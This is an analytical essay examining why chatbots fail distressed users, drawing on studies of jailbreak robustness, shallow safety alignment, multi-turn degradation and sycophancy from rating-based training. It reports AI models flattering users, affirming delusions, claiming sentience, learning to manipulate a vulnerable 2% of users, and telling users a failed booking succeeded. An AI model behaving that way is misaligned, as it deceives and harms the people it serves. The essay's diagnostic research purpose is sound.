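The failure rates in some tests are also far too high to be explained by rare weak spots. *SAFE-Teen* (2026) reports 32,555 simulated conversations between teenagers and 18 chatbots about urgent dangers, health, identity and relationships. The chatbots failed 43.3% of the 22 safety criteria, or 24.9% when the system prompt took into account that the user was a teenager. Failing a criterion is not the same as giving a dangerous reply, and simulated teenagers may not behave like real ones, but a 43% failure rate looks like average behaviour. The change to the system prompt removed about two-fifths of the failures, which also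 suggests a general tendency that an instruction can correct, since one prompt seems unlikely to repair many unrelated weak spots.

Failures can recur often for one person. In the logs that Moore and colleagues collected, 19 people had 4,761 conversations, about 250 each, and most of the chatbots' messages were sycophantic. The chatbots also reacted predictably to certain messages. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely as usual to express it within the next three messages, and 3.9 times as likely to claim or imply that it was sentient.

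A failure that recurs in separate conversations is stronger evidence against chance than one that lasts for many turns of a single conversation. One accident at turn 5 could set a precedent that the model follows until turn 200. A new conversation starts without that precedent, unless the product's memory or the user brings it back.

Rewording the messages would be a sharper test. Attacks that depend on exact wording often fail after a small change, so several defences against jailbreaks alter the input at random or replace words with synonyms. The plainly worded questions of Addepalli and colleagues held up much better against those defences than other attacks did. At least some failures in ordinary use seem just as robust. The Atlantic's journalists got ritual instructions from ChatGPT in separate conversations, each asking their own questions. Someone with access to real logs could paraphrase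 the user's messages in a few hundred failed conversations and count how often the failure recurs. If it usually does, the failures occur across a broad kind of conversation, and fixing individual weak spots will not help much.

Chance is a more convincing explanation for the strangest cases, such as Gemini's message to Vidhay Reddy and Yuanbao's insults. The users were asking for help with homework and code, where chatbots usually behave well, and nothing they wrote seems to have invited abuse. Either a weak spot or an unlikely output sampled at random would explain these cases. They did much less damage than the long, intimate conversations in the lawsuits, which chance explains poorly.

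### Is nobody searching?

The second step also assumes that ordinary use involves no search, which is true if a search means an attacker testing prompts. But ordinary use of chatbots contains several optimizers, which are processes that search for or select inputs or behaviours by how well they score on some goal, and none of these requires malice.

A user who dislikes an answer can reword the question or press a button to get another reply, and each attempt is a new draw. If 2% of the replies to some question are harmful, the chance that at least one of 30 attempts produces a harmful reply is

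1 − 0.98³⁰ ≈ 45%.

The person also tends to stop at the answer they were hoping for, so the reply they act on is not typical. If they were hoping for something harmful, that reply is likely to be among the worst.

Whether repeated rephrasing is a search for failures depends on what the person wants. Someone who rewords a request for forbidden instructions after every refusal is searching for a failure, because only a failure will satisfy them. A woman who keeps rephrasing her worries until the chatbot agrees that her husband is spying on her is searching for agreement, even though that agreement is a failure if he isn't spying. Her use is ordinary unless she chooses her words to get past the safeguards. The simulated teenagers in *SAFE-Teen* similarly pushed back on answers. When the system prompt did not mention teenagers, this pushback raised failures on diagnosis, medication and substance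 misuse for more than 80% of the chatbots, by 10–12 percentage points overall.

Memory stores notes and supplies them later, whether the earlier conversation went well or badly, so it doesn't search for weak spots by itself. But it can preserve the results of the user's choices. Suppose a man starts ten conversations and returns only to the one in which the chatbot seemed to become conscious. He has selected one version of the chatbot out of ten, and a product that remembers that conversation will carry that version into his next one.

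Some of the people studied by Moore and colleagues did this deliberately. They devised rituals and coded messages to transfer "their" chatbot to a new session and check that it was still the same one. The user who pasted a text into new conversations to restore the chatbot's personality also kept revising that text and reusing the versions they preferred. That user was searching for a way past the safeguards, but the others seem mostly to have wanted to keep a companion. Even so, they were selecting for a chatbot that claimed to be conscious, a claim its safeguards should have prevented.

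A developer that trains its model on users' approval runs the largest of these searches. The developer is looking for approval, but the search also produces failures when people approve of something that harms them. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams and Carroll, 2024) found in simulations that models trained on user feedback learned to single out users who were open to manipulation, even when these were only 2% of users, and behaved properly with everyone else. An attacker changes the input until it reaches a weak spot in a fixed model, whereas training on approval changes the model itself, so weak spots can develop at the inputs that vulnerable people already send. Those people would then reach them regularly, not by chance.

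Any of these kinds of selection makes the third step of the argument more likely to be true, because selection finds failures faster than chance would. For the same reason, a test with one reply per turn underestimates the risk for people who ask for several. Suppose a user who believes he is being followed gets five replies to each message and continues from the one he likes best. If 2% of replies confirm his belief and he always prefers those, he will choose a confirming reply about 10% of the time (1 − 0.98⁵). A developer could measure this effect by letting the simulated user in its tests choose among several replies at each turn.

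## Whether long and personal conversations fall outside the training

Users choosing the reply they like best can choose a bad one only if the chatbot offers it. Chatbots seem to offer bad replies much more often in long, intimate conversations than when asked for code, perhaps because safety training hardly covered long, intimate conversations.

The distribution-shift explanation is that safety training consists mostly of short exchanges in which any danger is explicit, so the trained behaviour carries over only partly to the long, emotional and ambiguous conversations that also occur in ordinary use. Microsoft described a similar mismatch when it admitted that it had not fully envisioned people chatting with Bing for entertainment.

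Training improves a model's average performance over its examples, so a rare kind of conversation has little influence on the result. Suppose long personal conversations make up 0.1% of the safety examples but 3% of use, and the model fails in 20% of them and in 0.5% of everything else. A test with the same mix as the training data would find failures in about 0.52% of conversations, so the developer would hardly notice the problem. In use the rate would be about 1.1%, and more than half of the failures would come from long personal conversations.

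### What is known about the training data

No developer of a major chatbot appears to have published how long the conversations in its safety training are, or how many of them concern loneliness, mania or a failing marriage. *Speak Out of Turn* (2024), citing papers from 2022, described multi-turn dialogue as uncommon in safety training and said that testers who probed models for weaknesses usually kept to one topic. That was fair to the research published at the time, but commercial training has probably changed a great deal since.

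OpenAI has revealed more about the content of its training conversations than about their length. In August 2025 it gave an example of a danger that ChatGPT might still miss. A user says enthusiastically that he can drive around the clock because he realised he was invincible after two nights without sleep. ChatGPT might take this as play and reinforce the idea by exploring it with curiosity.

Two months later OpenAI added emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide to the standard safety tests for new models. It also made its published rules more explicit that a model should not affirm ungrounded beliefs that may be linked to distress, and should pay closer attention to indirect signs of suicidal thoughts. Earlier training may have included some conversations of this kind, but without a standard test the company could easily have missed that the training wasn't working.

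### Why safety training may reach less far than ability

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) gave an early account of why safe behaviour might fail to carry over. Pre-training uses much more text, and more varied text, than safety training does, so a model acquires many abilities that safety training doesn't cover. When an input calls on one of these abilities, the model responds competently but without the safe behaviour. Wei and colleagues called this mismatched generalization. They argued that making models larger would not fix it and might make it worse, unless developers extended safety training to cover the wider range of abilities.

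The evidence in "Jailbroken: How Does LLM Safety Training Fail?" came from jailbreaks of GPT-4 and an early Claude that used inputs safety training was unlikely to contain. An anxious person's messages are much less unusual. The paper's explanation still applies to them in principle, because a model that has learned from novels, letters and forum threads can keep up an intimate exchange for hours, whether or not its safety training included one. But the messages are in plain language, which safety training did include, so more of the safe behaviour would probably carry over than in the jailbreaks.

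Even on requests that training does cover, its effect may not extend far into the reply. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, compared models before and after safety training, token by token, on harmful answers to 330 harmful requests. At each position they measured how far the two models' predictions for the next token differed, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

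D = Σ p(w) × log(p(w) / q(w)).

Here p(w) and q(w) are the probabilities that the safety-trained and untrained models give to token w, and the sum runs over all possible tokens. Suppose the untrained model would begin a refusal 10% of the time and the trained one 96%. With refusing and not refusing as the only two outcomes, D is 0.96 × log(9.6) + 0.04 × log(0.044), or about 2.0. If the two models give the same probabilities for the fiftieth token, D is zero there.

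In Meta's Llama 2 and Google's Gemma, the difference was large for the first few tokens and much smaller afterwards, so safety training had mainly changed how the models began their replies. After this training, Llama 2 opened 96.1% of its replies to these requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize".

Starting a reply with a refusal is nearly enough to prevent harmful answers, even in models without safety training. When Qi and colleagues made such models start with "I apologize, but I cannot", the share of harmful replies fell from 68.6% to 2.1% for Llama 2 and from 85.4% to 1.0% for Gemma. The models had learned in pre-training that text that begins as a refusal usually continues as one.

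Qi and colleagues trace the shortcut to the data. People who write example answers for training don't write ones that start to help with a crime and then stop. In reinforcement learning, a model that always opens with a refusal never produces the harmful continuation that would lower its score, so the training has nothing to correct.

If safety training works mainly through the opening words of a reply, this could matter a lot for people in distress, although Qi and colleagues did not study them. Good and bad replies to someone who feels betrayed by her family can both start with sympathy. After "That sounds exhausting," a chatbot might suggest that she ring a friend or agree that her sister is plotting against her, and such training would do little to affect which it does. Long conversations may pose a similar problem if training examples seldom show an assistant changing course after confirming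 a delusion for forty turns.

Qi and colleagues trained a model to recover from a bad start by adding examples that begin badly and then return to a refusal, which made the model more resistant to several kinds of attack. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that training in stages suppressed unsafe text about three times as strongly overall as a standard method, and 2.7 times as strongly between the 20th and 100th tokens of a reply. Shallow safety therefore seems to result from particular training methods that developers can change, but outsiders can't tell how much of it remains in ChatGPT or Claude.

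A model may also represent a danger internally without its reply reflecting that. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that the internal states of the models it tested separated harmful text from harmless text better as the harmful text grew longer. The separation was clear only at special tokens, such as the marker that opens the assistant's turn, and was much weaker in the words of the reply itself. This may have happened with Gemini, which could afterwards describe how it had failed "Lee".

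### Tasks that arrive in pieces

The best-known evidence that models do worse over several turns comes from ordinary tasks. In *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2026, first released in May 2025) took about 100 instructions for each of six tasks, including writing code, solving arithmetic problems and summarising documents. They split each one into pieces and had a simulated user reveal at most one piece per turn.

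One test problem concerns a man who buys a house for $80,000 and spends $50,000 on repairs, which raise its value by 150%. In the split version, the user first asks how much profit a friend made on his home, then gives the price, the repairs and the increase in separate messages. A model that guesses the selling price after the second message may still be relying on that guess after the last.

The researchers tested 15 models, ran every instruction ten times per setting, and simulated more than 200,000 conversations. Scores were 39% lower on average when the instruction arrived in pieces. When the model received the same pieces as a single list, it kept 95% of its original score, so the rewording wasn't to blame. (The 39% averages the percentage falls across tasks and models. The paper also gives overall scores of 90% and 65%, which is a fall of only 28%.)

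Laban and colleagues divided the fall into lost ability and lost reliability. They measured ability by the 90th percentile of a model's scores on the same instruction, roughly its best run in ten, and unreliability by the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles. Ability fell by 16% and unreliability rose by 112%. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 83 in its good runs and 70 in its bad ones when it had the whole instruction, but 71 and 20 when it got the instruction in pieces.

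The models often answered too early, filled the gaps with assumptions and then built on their own mistakes. Telling them in the system prompt to expect instructions in pieces raised scores by only about 1%. Having the user repeat everything said so far at every turn helped more, by 15–20%. OpenAI's safety summaries similarly carry earlier signs of danger into a new conversation.

Two follow-ups disagree somewhat about the cause. *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026) argues that the models have the ability but misread what the user means, partly because the simulated user never corrects a wrong assumption. Rewriting the user's messages to make their meaning explicit recovered much of the loss. *Found in Conversation* (2026) trained five open-weight models to end a split conversation with the same answers they gave when they received everything at once,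 which largely closed the gap. Neither result suggests that the loss is a fixed property of language models.

### What a fall in task performance says about safety

None of these tasks involved a person in danger, and Laban and colleagues call their study a controlled stress test, not a measurement of natural conversation. The study is most relevant to missed signs of danger. A man who asks for help finding a new home for his dog may be preparing for suicide, but a model may have to combine that request with something he wrote eighty turns earlier to recognize this. Laban's tasks show that models often fail to combine information from different turns.

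*A Prompt-Masked Pilot for History-Dependent Safety Degradation in Multi-Turn Conversational Agents*, by Liu, Zheng and colleagues, describes a related problem, in which a conversation accumulates unsupported premises that a single-message test would miss. The pilot covers only 27 conversations of 12 turns each. But the comparison with delusions is reasonable, because in both cases later replies build on a false premise, though the model supplies it in the house problem and the user often does in a delusional spiral.

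The loss of reliability is the more worrying half of the result. A user who gets a poor summary can ask for another, but a suicidal person may act on a single bad reply. Laban and colleagues also scored each conversation by its best answer, which suits a summary, but a safety test would have to use the worst reply, so the same unreliability would lower the score more.

The study provides much less evidence about outright harmful content. A model that loses track of a request is also less able to carry out a dangerous one, and a model can refuse a plain request for a method of self-harm without using information from several turns. The study provides no evidence about chatbots that insult people.

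### Adding the missing conversations

If the failures occur because training left out certain kinds of conversation, adding those conversations should reduce failures, and should do so more in those conversations than in others. A model trained without them should fail as soon as it is used in such a conversation, rather than gradually getting worse.

The clearest test of the first prediction involves models that process both images and text. *SaFeR-Steer* (2026) compared two ways of training small models on single exchanges. Both produced models that scored about 73 out of 100 for safety in single exchanges but only 27 and 24 over several turns. Models trained on conversations of several turns were safer in both settings. This is direct evidence that safe behaviour learned from single exchanges may not carry over to longer conversations, though only for a kind of model that few people confide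 in.

OpenAI's October 2025 retraining is a rough test on a real product. Scores for emotional reliance and mental health, which the retraining focused on, rose by 47 and 65 points. In ten older categories, such as hate, harassment and help with crime, the average of OpenAI's reported scores rose from about 81% to 86%. A general improvement would have raised all the scores by similar amounts. The two new tests used cases chosen to be hard, which exaggerates the contrast but is unlikely to explain a gap this wide.

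More recent company figures are consistent with this. OpenAI claims that its newer models followed its safety policies in roughly 99% of replies in long simulated conversations about self-harm, compared with 86% for an earlier model, according to a Wall Street Journal report of October 2026 relayed in Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end*.

Independent tests are less favourable and suggest that progress has come mostly where the danger is explicit. Axios' *Study* (2026) reports that Transluce, a nonprofit that studies AI behaviour, simulated more than 50,000 conversations with suicidal, psychotic or manic users. Most models were still too willing to help with farewell notes and similar tasks when the user's distress should have been apparent. Clinicians working for Mpathic, a company that the leading developers pay for advice, got a similar result. In Axios'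 *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026), its co-founder said that many systems do fairly well when the risk is very explicit but almost all struggle with subtler signals, and that the advice tends to get worse in long conversations.

The Los Angeles Times article *ChatGPT's teen safeguards failed to alert parents during suicide conversations, report finds* (2026) describes a test of ChatGPT for Teens, a version with extra protections that OpenAI announced in August 2026. Researchers for Common Sense Media, an organisation that rates media and technology for families, posed as teenagers on more than a dozen new accounts and discussed suicide, self-harm or eating disorders for up to an hour. The accounts registered as their parents' received only a handful of alerts, and in many conversations ChatGPT did not refer the user to professional help when it should have. OpenAI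 objected that most of the testing may have taken place before parental controls were fully active. That could explain the missing alerts, but it seems unlikely to explain the missing referrals, because referring users to help is part of the model's trained behaviour.

Even if adding long or personal conversations to training reduces the failures, that doesn't prove their absence was the cause. If training had rewarded a bad habit, new examples that penalised it would reduce it too. *Found in Conversation* comes closer to separating these explanations, because its models learned only from their own answers. They could already solve the tasks and only had to learn to do so over several turns. Nobody seems to have done the same for safety, by training a model to respond to a long conversation as it would to a short message containing the same facts.

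### Failing at once

The evidence on the second prediction is mixed. Grok 4.1 Fast gave risky replies to Lee's delusional messages even without earlier conversation, and in simulated crises more than half of the harmful replies came in the early stages, when distress showed only indirectly. But GPT-4o's average risk score for Lee nearly tripled when it read the whole history. If the problem were simply that its training didn't cover messages like his, it should have done almost as badly from the start.

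Grok may have done so badly, and GPT-5.2 so well, because GPT-5.2 received training that Grok lacked, but this is a guess. Only the developers know which models had the training, so no one else can test the prediction properly.

### Length or ambiguity

Some of the decline begins too early for length to be its cause. Laban and colleagues tested 31 instructions, both whole and split into two to eight pieces given over successive turns. GPT-4o's good and bad runs scored 100 and 81 with the whole instruction, 87 and 38 with two pieces, and 90 and 19 with eight, so most of the loss of reliability came with the second turn. Nearly all the conversations in the study were also short, typically under 8,000 tokens, a small fraction of what these models can process.

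A product built for conversation must have been trained on two-turn exchanges. The models seem to lack practice with requests whose meaning depends on several messages, and such requests can occur in conversations of any length. These instructions were harder than average, which may have made the drop at the second turn unusually steep.

Length itself has some effect. *Context Rot* (2025), a technical report from Chroma, which sells database software for AI applications, tested 18 models and found that they became less reliable as the input grew, even on simple tasks. This kind of decline would affect conversations about tax returns as well as those about suicide, so if a chatbot does worse at turn 200, its safety training is not necessarily the cause.

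Some studies even found that models refused more as the context grew. In the persona study, for example, models became more likely to refuse unsafe questions as their assigned roles faded. This result counts strongly against the claim that long conversations as such fall outside safety training. It counts much less against the claim about ambiguity, because safety training best covers blunt requests like the study's test questions.

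The explanation is therefore stronger without its emphasis on length. Personal conversations are risky because their danger is often implicit and spread over several messages. Long ones are riskier partly because the danger can be spread over more messages.

### Naming the gap in advance

Being outside the training explains a failure only if someone can identify beforehand which conversations are outside it and will therefore go wrong. Adam Raine's months of conversations with ChatGPT were unlike most training examples, but so were thousands of conversations that ended well, and a two-hour discussion of beekeeping probably is too.

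In August 2025, OpenAI publicly described a weakness in how ChatGPT responded to people in a manic state and promised training to address it. The company knew about the weakness because ChatGPT had already failed. Two months later, it reported a large improvement on a test for psychosis and mania, but it had designed both the test and the training.

Developers could test this explanation better by sorting their training examples and a sample of real conversations by subject, length and how explicit the danger is. They could then publish a list of the kinds that are common in use but rare in training, before measuring how often each kind goes wrong. If failures were no more frequent in the listed kinds than in the others, that would be evidence against the explanation. The explanation also implies that chatbots should behave well on subjects that training covers thoroughly. Yuanbao's insults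 to people who wanted help with code are a counterexample, though a rare one.

Outsiders can run a simpler check on any chatbot, modelled on the single list that Laban and colleagues used as a control. They take a conversation in which the chatbot failed, have a clinician condense the user's side into one plain message, and send that message to the same model in a new chat. If the chatbot answers the summary safely, it has learned the right behaviour but does not apply it when the facts arrive gradually. If it fails on the summary too, the conversation's length was not the problem, and training either never taught the right answer or taught the wrong one.

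## Whether training itself produces the behaviour

When a chatbot gives a bad answer even though a single plain message contains all the facts, it may have learned that answer in training. This can happen with ordinary requests like those the chatbot was trained on. If a woman asks whether she was right to stop speaking to her sister, for example, the chatbot may say yes because approving answers to similar questions scored well in training.

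This explanation is easier to test than the other two. If training produces a behaviour, it should appear even in short chats, begin when a newly trained model is released and stop when the developer withdraws that model. OpenAI unintentionally ran something close to this test in April 2025, when it released an update to GPT-4o and withdrew it within days.

### The April 2025 update of GPT-4o

OpenAI published two accounts of what happened. In the shorter one, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it admitted focusing too much on short-term feedback. The longer one, from 2 May, gives the details.

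The update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One added a reward signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, which OpenAI considered useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes had each looked beneficial alone but together weakened the main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

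A small change in the weights of the training signals can make a flattering reply score higher than a frank one. Suppose the flattering reply scores one point lower on the main signal and three points higher on the thumbs signal. If the thumbs signal has 10% of the weight, the frank reply still scores higher overall, because 0.9 × (−1) + 0.1 × 3 = −0.6. At 30%, the flattering reply scores higher, because 0.7 × (−1) + 0.3 × 3 = 0.2.

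Before the release, the new model did well on OpenAI's offline tests, which run it on fixed sets of questions. The company also gave it to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were looking mainly at tone and style, and OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy. OpenAI released the model because of the users' response, and later called that the wrong decision.

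The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday OpenAI had decided that the new version was not good enough, so it changed the system prompt and then restored the previous version.

OpenAI then promised that problems with a model's behaviour, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, could block a release even when the measurements looked good. It also added sycophancy to its release tests, planned trials with volunteers, and said it would announce even subtle updates. Another remedy was to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. That should help with flattery people tire of, but it may not help someone with a growing delusion, who could stay satisfied for months.

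In its first account, OpenAI described thumbs-up ratings as an ordinary part of how it teaches its models, but in its second it called them an additional signal that came with this update. Outsiders therefore can't tell how much earlier versions had learned from users' ratings. OpenAI also published no measurements of sycophancy before and after the update. It could have checked its diagnosis by training several versions, each without one of the changes, and comparing how often they agreed with false claims.

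### Why ratings come to favour agreement

Long before this update, researchers suspected that training on ratings encouraged sycophancy. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, all now long out of date. When users challenged its correct answers by asking whether it was sure, Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions.

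To find out whether ratings could be responsible, the researchers took 15,000 pairs of replies for which people had chosen the more helpful one. GPT-4 compared the replies in each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness and agreement with the user's views. The researchers then fitted a formula that predicts the choice:

probability that people prefer A to B = σ(α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃).

Each φ is 1 if reply A has more of that feature than B, −1 if it has less, and 0 if they are equal. Each α is the weight of that feature, and σ turns the sum into a probability. Agreement with the user's views was consistently among the best predictors, though not always the best. People also favoured truthful replies. No single feature changed the probability by more than about 6 percentage points.

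Such a weak preference can still have a large effect, because reinforcement learning amplifies it. Developers usually penalise a model for moving far from its starting point. With that penalty, if two kinds of reply differ only in whether they agree with the user, the best the model can do is

new odds of agreeing = old odds × e^(d/β),

where d is the extra reward for agreeing and β is the strength of the penalty. If people prefer the agreeing reply 56% of the time, a typical preference model sets d at log(0.56/0.44), or about 0.24. With β = 0.1, the odds grow about elevenfold, so a model that used to agree with 20% of false claims would agree with about 74%.

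This exaggerates the danger, because people also reward truth, which counts against agreement when the user is wrong. When Sharma and colleagues optimised replies against the preference model behind Claude 2, some forms of sycophancy increased and others decreased. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proves more generally that sycophancy grows if sycophantic replies are overrepresented among the highest-scoring ones. For example, if a model agrees with a false claim in 30% of its replies but in 45% of its best-scoring ones, training will make it agree more often.

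Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta (2026) have since narrowed the claim about ratings. Their paper, *From Preference Data to Personalization*, distinguishes justified from unjustified agreement with the user's claim. In the ratings used in the 2023 study, people preferred the more agreeable reply 35.5% of the time and the less agreeable one 24.9% of the time, a gap of 10.6 points. The gap was 8.6 points on Chatbot Arena, a public site where people compare two models' answers, and only 1.5 points in ratings collected from people in five countries. The gap was often widest where the user was right, so much of it is harmless.

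The exceptions are more worrying. When users of Chatbot Arena made a mistaken claim about morals or personal relations, the gap was 23.4 points, compared with −2.3 points for such claims in the five-country ratings. Arena's voters judge answers to their own questions, as people do when they press ChatGPT's thumbs-up button. OpenAI may therefore have added ratings from the people most inclined to reward undeserved agreement. Claude's users also gave a thumbs up more often than average to conversations that risked distorting their beliefs. But Bhattacharjee and colleagues analysed the ratings without training a model on them, so they did not measure how much sycophancy such votes would produce.

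### Singling out vulnerable users

Training on users' ratings can also teach a model to treat some people much worse than others. Williams and Carroll trained Llama 3 8B, a small Meta model that had already received safety training, on ratings from simulated users. Some of these users confided that they were tempted by drugs, theft or violence. Others wanted to book a ticket, were considering something risky or asked about politics. The conversations lasted only one or two turns.

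After each round, the researchers updated the model with Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, which learns from thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of individual replies and doesn't need pairs to compare. The new version then talked to more users. Within a few rounds, the model was encouraging people to use drugs or commit violence if that was what they wanted to hear. When the booking tool failed, the model often told users that their booking had succeeded, because users could not see the error and rated good news higher.

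In these first experiments, every user rewarded bad replies. The researchers then made the therapy-like conversations more realistic by having only some users do so. Those users' backgrounds suggested that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, while the other users came across as independent. The model still learned to single out the gullible group when it made up only 2% of users, even when their backgrounds did not state that they were gullible.

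Tests that average over users miss this because they include few or no vulnerable people. Suppose a model encourages harm in half of the vulnerable 2% and in nobody else. It would fail about ten people in a random sample of 1,000 users, and might fail none in a standard test, whose questions don't reveal who is asking. A trial with real users could even make the model look better. If approval rose from 50% to 90% among vulnerable users only, overall approval would rise by 0.8 points, which a developer would probably take for a small improvement.

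Williams and Carroll found much the same with public tests for sycophancy and toxicity, on which a model trained with 2% vulnerable users scored no differently from the original. Mixing safety examples into the training did little to stop the harmful behaviour but improved the test scores, which could give a developer false confidence. Filtering out conversations that another model judged harmful worked better in some settings. In the booking conversations, filtering stopped the model from lying about the result, but the model learned to talk users out of the trip instead.

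The researchers designed the experiment's vulnerable users to reward harm, so it can't show how common such people are or whether a commercial chatbot has learned to find them. But if they exist and something in the context identifies them, training can reward a chatbot for treating them differently. OpenAI noticed its April mistake in two days, probably because the update flattered so many people. An update that flattered only one user in fifty would have been much harder to notice.

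### Training for warmth

A developer may also teach a model to agree without rewarding agreement. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (*Nature*, 2026), Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher had GPT-4o rewrite the chatbot's replies in 1,617 donated conversations, making the tone warmer without changing the content. They then trained five models, including GPT-4o and two versions of Llama, to imitate the rewritten replies.

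The researchers tested the original and the warm models on questions with definite answers. The originals got 4–35% of them wrong, depending on the task. The warm models' error rates were higher by 8.6 percentage points on medical questions, 8.4 on common misconceptions, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on general knowledge. The gap also depended on what else the user wrote.

| What the user's message contained | Extra errors by warm models (percentage points) |
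|---|---|
| The question alone | 7.4 |
| The question and admiration for the chatbot | 5.2 |
| The question and an expression of sadness | 11.9 |
| The question and a mistaken belief about the answer | 11 |
| The question, a mistaken belief and an expression of emotion | 12.1 |

These figures come from several statistical models, so the small differences between them mean little. Ibrahim and colleagues report an increase of 10 to 30 points in their abstract. That is more than the average for any of the four tasks and presumably describes the worst-affected conditions.

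In an example from the Oxford Internet Institute's *Friendly AI chatbots make more mistakes* (2026), a user said they thought Hitler had escaped to Argentina and asked whether he had. The original model answered that Hitler had killed himself in Berlin. The version trained to be warm called the escape an intriguing piece of history and claimed that declassified documents supported the idea.

The training process alone did not cause the errors. Three of the models stayed about as accurate or improved when the researchers trained them on replies rewritten in a cold, concise style. The warm models also did about as well as the originals on standard tests of mathematics and of refusing harmful requests, and all but the smallest did so on general knowledge. Those tests would therefore have missed the problem, as OpenAI's tests did in April 2025.

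The models became less accurate even though the rewriting was meant to leave the facts unchanged, which the researchers checked on 50 replies. The persona account is a plausible explanation. In ordinary writing, warm people often avoid contradicting a friend who is upset, so training a model to sound like them may also make it reluctant to disagree. Ibrahim and colleagues propose a similar mechanism but did not test it.

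If this is right, examples of warm people who stand their ground should help. Cheung and Yang (2026) tried something close to this in *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning*. They found that training for warmth also made models easier to jailbreak, which Ibrahim and colleagues' refusal test had not shown. They then rewrote the users' side of the training conversations to be disagreeable and paired it with warm, calming replies, which they report made the models harder to jailbreak. The same approach might reduce agreement with false beliefs, but jailbreak tests don't measure that.

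Ibrahim and colleagues' results fit the complaints about chatbots unusually well, because the warm models did worst with users who were sad. However, commercial developers use more elaborate training than the study did, and people may seldom combine sadness with a factual question.

### Tracing a trait to its training data

Before training a model, developers can use persona vectors, which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025, to look for examples that would change its character. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes how the method turns a plain description of a trait, such as "tends to flatter the user", into a direction inside the model. The developer has the model write replies that show the trait and replies that don't, then subtracts the average activations of the second group from those of the first. Lu and colleagues built the Assistant Axis in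 much the same way, but for the whole assistant character instead of a single trait. As with the axis, a developer can push the model's activations along this direction to strengthen or weaken the trait, or measure where each reply lies along it to monitor the trait during a conversation.

The same measurement can flag training data likely to increase sycophancy. Suppose a model's own replies to some questions have an average position of 0.4 along its sycophancy vector, and the replies in a new training set average 1.1. Training on that set will probably make the model more sycophantic, and the developer can remove the examples furthest along the vector. If the training data consists of people's ratings, the developer can compare the replies they preferred with the ones they rejected. If the preferred replies were consistently further along the vector, training on the ratings would reward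 sycophancy, whatever the raters intended.

OpenAI could have checked its thumbs-up data this way in April 2025, but only if someone had thought to look for sycophancy, which its testers had not been told to do. The method can't flag a trait that nobody has described, and few developers would have built a vector for mentioning goblins. Ibrahim and colleagues' rewritten replies would also be worth measuring. Training on them made models sycophantic, so if they looked harmless along the sycophancy vector, the method would have missed the kind of side effect that a developer most needs to catch.

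### Short chats, updates and rollbacks

The first prediction, that the behaviour appears in short chats, holds well for agreement. The warm models failed on single questions, and the 11 models in the *Science* study approved of users' conduct after a single request. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, citing Bloomberg, describes a case involving an eating disorder in which ChatGPT gave a harmful reply to a single message during the April update.

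Bhattacharjee and colleagues also tested the effects of conversation length and personal information separately. They sent 14 models single messages designed to invite undeserved agreement, sometimes preceded by other text. A one-paragraph profile of the user raised the rate of undeserved agreement by 7 percentage points on average, and by 21 for GPT-4o Mini. A long conversation about unrelated mathematics, science and code lowered it by 1.5 points. Remembering details about a user may therefore make a chatbot more agreeable from the first turn of a new chat, although these profiles were synthetic and the messages deliberately difficult.

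But some of the behaviour develops during a conversation. GPT-4o was much riskier when given all 116 turns of Lee's delusional conversation than when given none. Training may have made it inclined to agree, and the longer conversation contained more claims for it to agree with.

The April episode fits the second prediction, since the flattery began with the update. It is also the best evidence against the other two explanations, at least for this case. People can't have changed what they wrote to ChatGPT much between Thursday and Monday, so neither rare weak spots nor unfamiliar conversations can explain the sudden change in its replies. But the episode doesn't show which part of the update was responsible, because OpenAI introduced all the changes together.

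The third prediction holds only in part. OpenAI described the restored version as more balanced, but it gave no figures, and its change to the system prompt had already reduced the flattery. More importantly, some of the worst behaviour came before the update. Adam Raine died on 11 April, two weeks before the rollout, so the replies his parents quote can't have come from the updated model. The version of GPT-4o that readily accepted Lee's delusions dated from 2024. Going back one version could therefore remove the extra flattery but not the older tendency to go along with users.

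That older tendency may also come from training. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o since May 2024, mostly to its personality and helpfulness, and staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy "for a while". But nobody outside the company can compare those versions. OpenAI retired GPT-4o in 2026, after newer models had replaced it as the default. Comparing GPT-4o with those models is a weaker test than the rollback, because they differ from it in many ways, including how much training they received on conversations with people in distress.

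Training on human ratings also explains only some kinds of failure. People don't reward a chatbot for telling a programmer to get lost, so ratings are a poor explanation for Yuanbao's insults or for Gemini's message to Vidhay Reddy.

### Agreement without live feedback

Models also agree too much when their developers have not trained them on live ratings from users. The warm models, for example, learned only by imitation. This is a good objection to blaming sycophancy in general on ChatGPT's thumbs-up button, but a much weaker one to the broader claim that training produces the behaviour, because models can also learn it from hired raters, AI judges and example replies.

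In one respect, hired raters are probably a less dangerous source of training feedback than users, because users reveal a great deal about themselves. Williams and Carroll point out that a model usually knows nothing about the hired rater who will judge its reply, so it can learn what pleases raters on average but not how to exploit a particular one.

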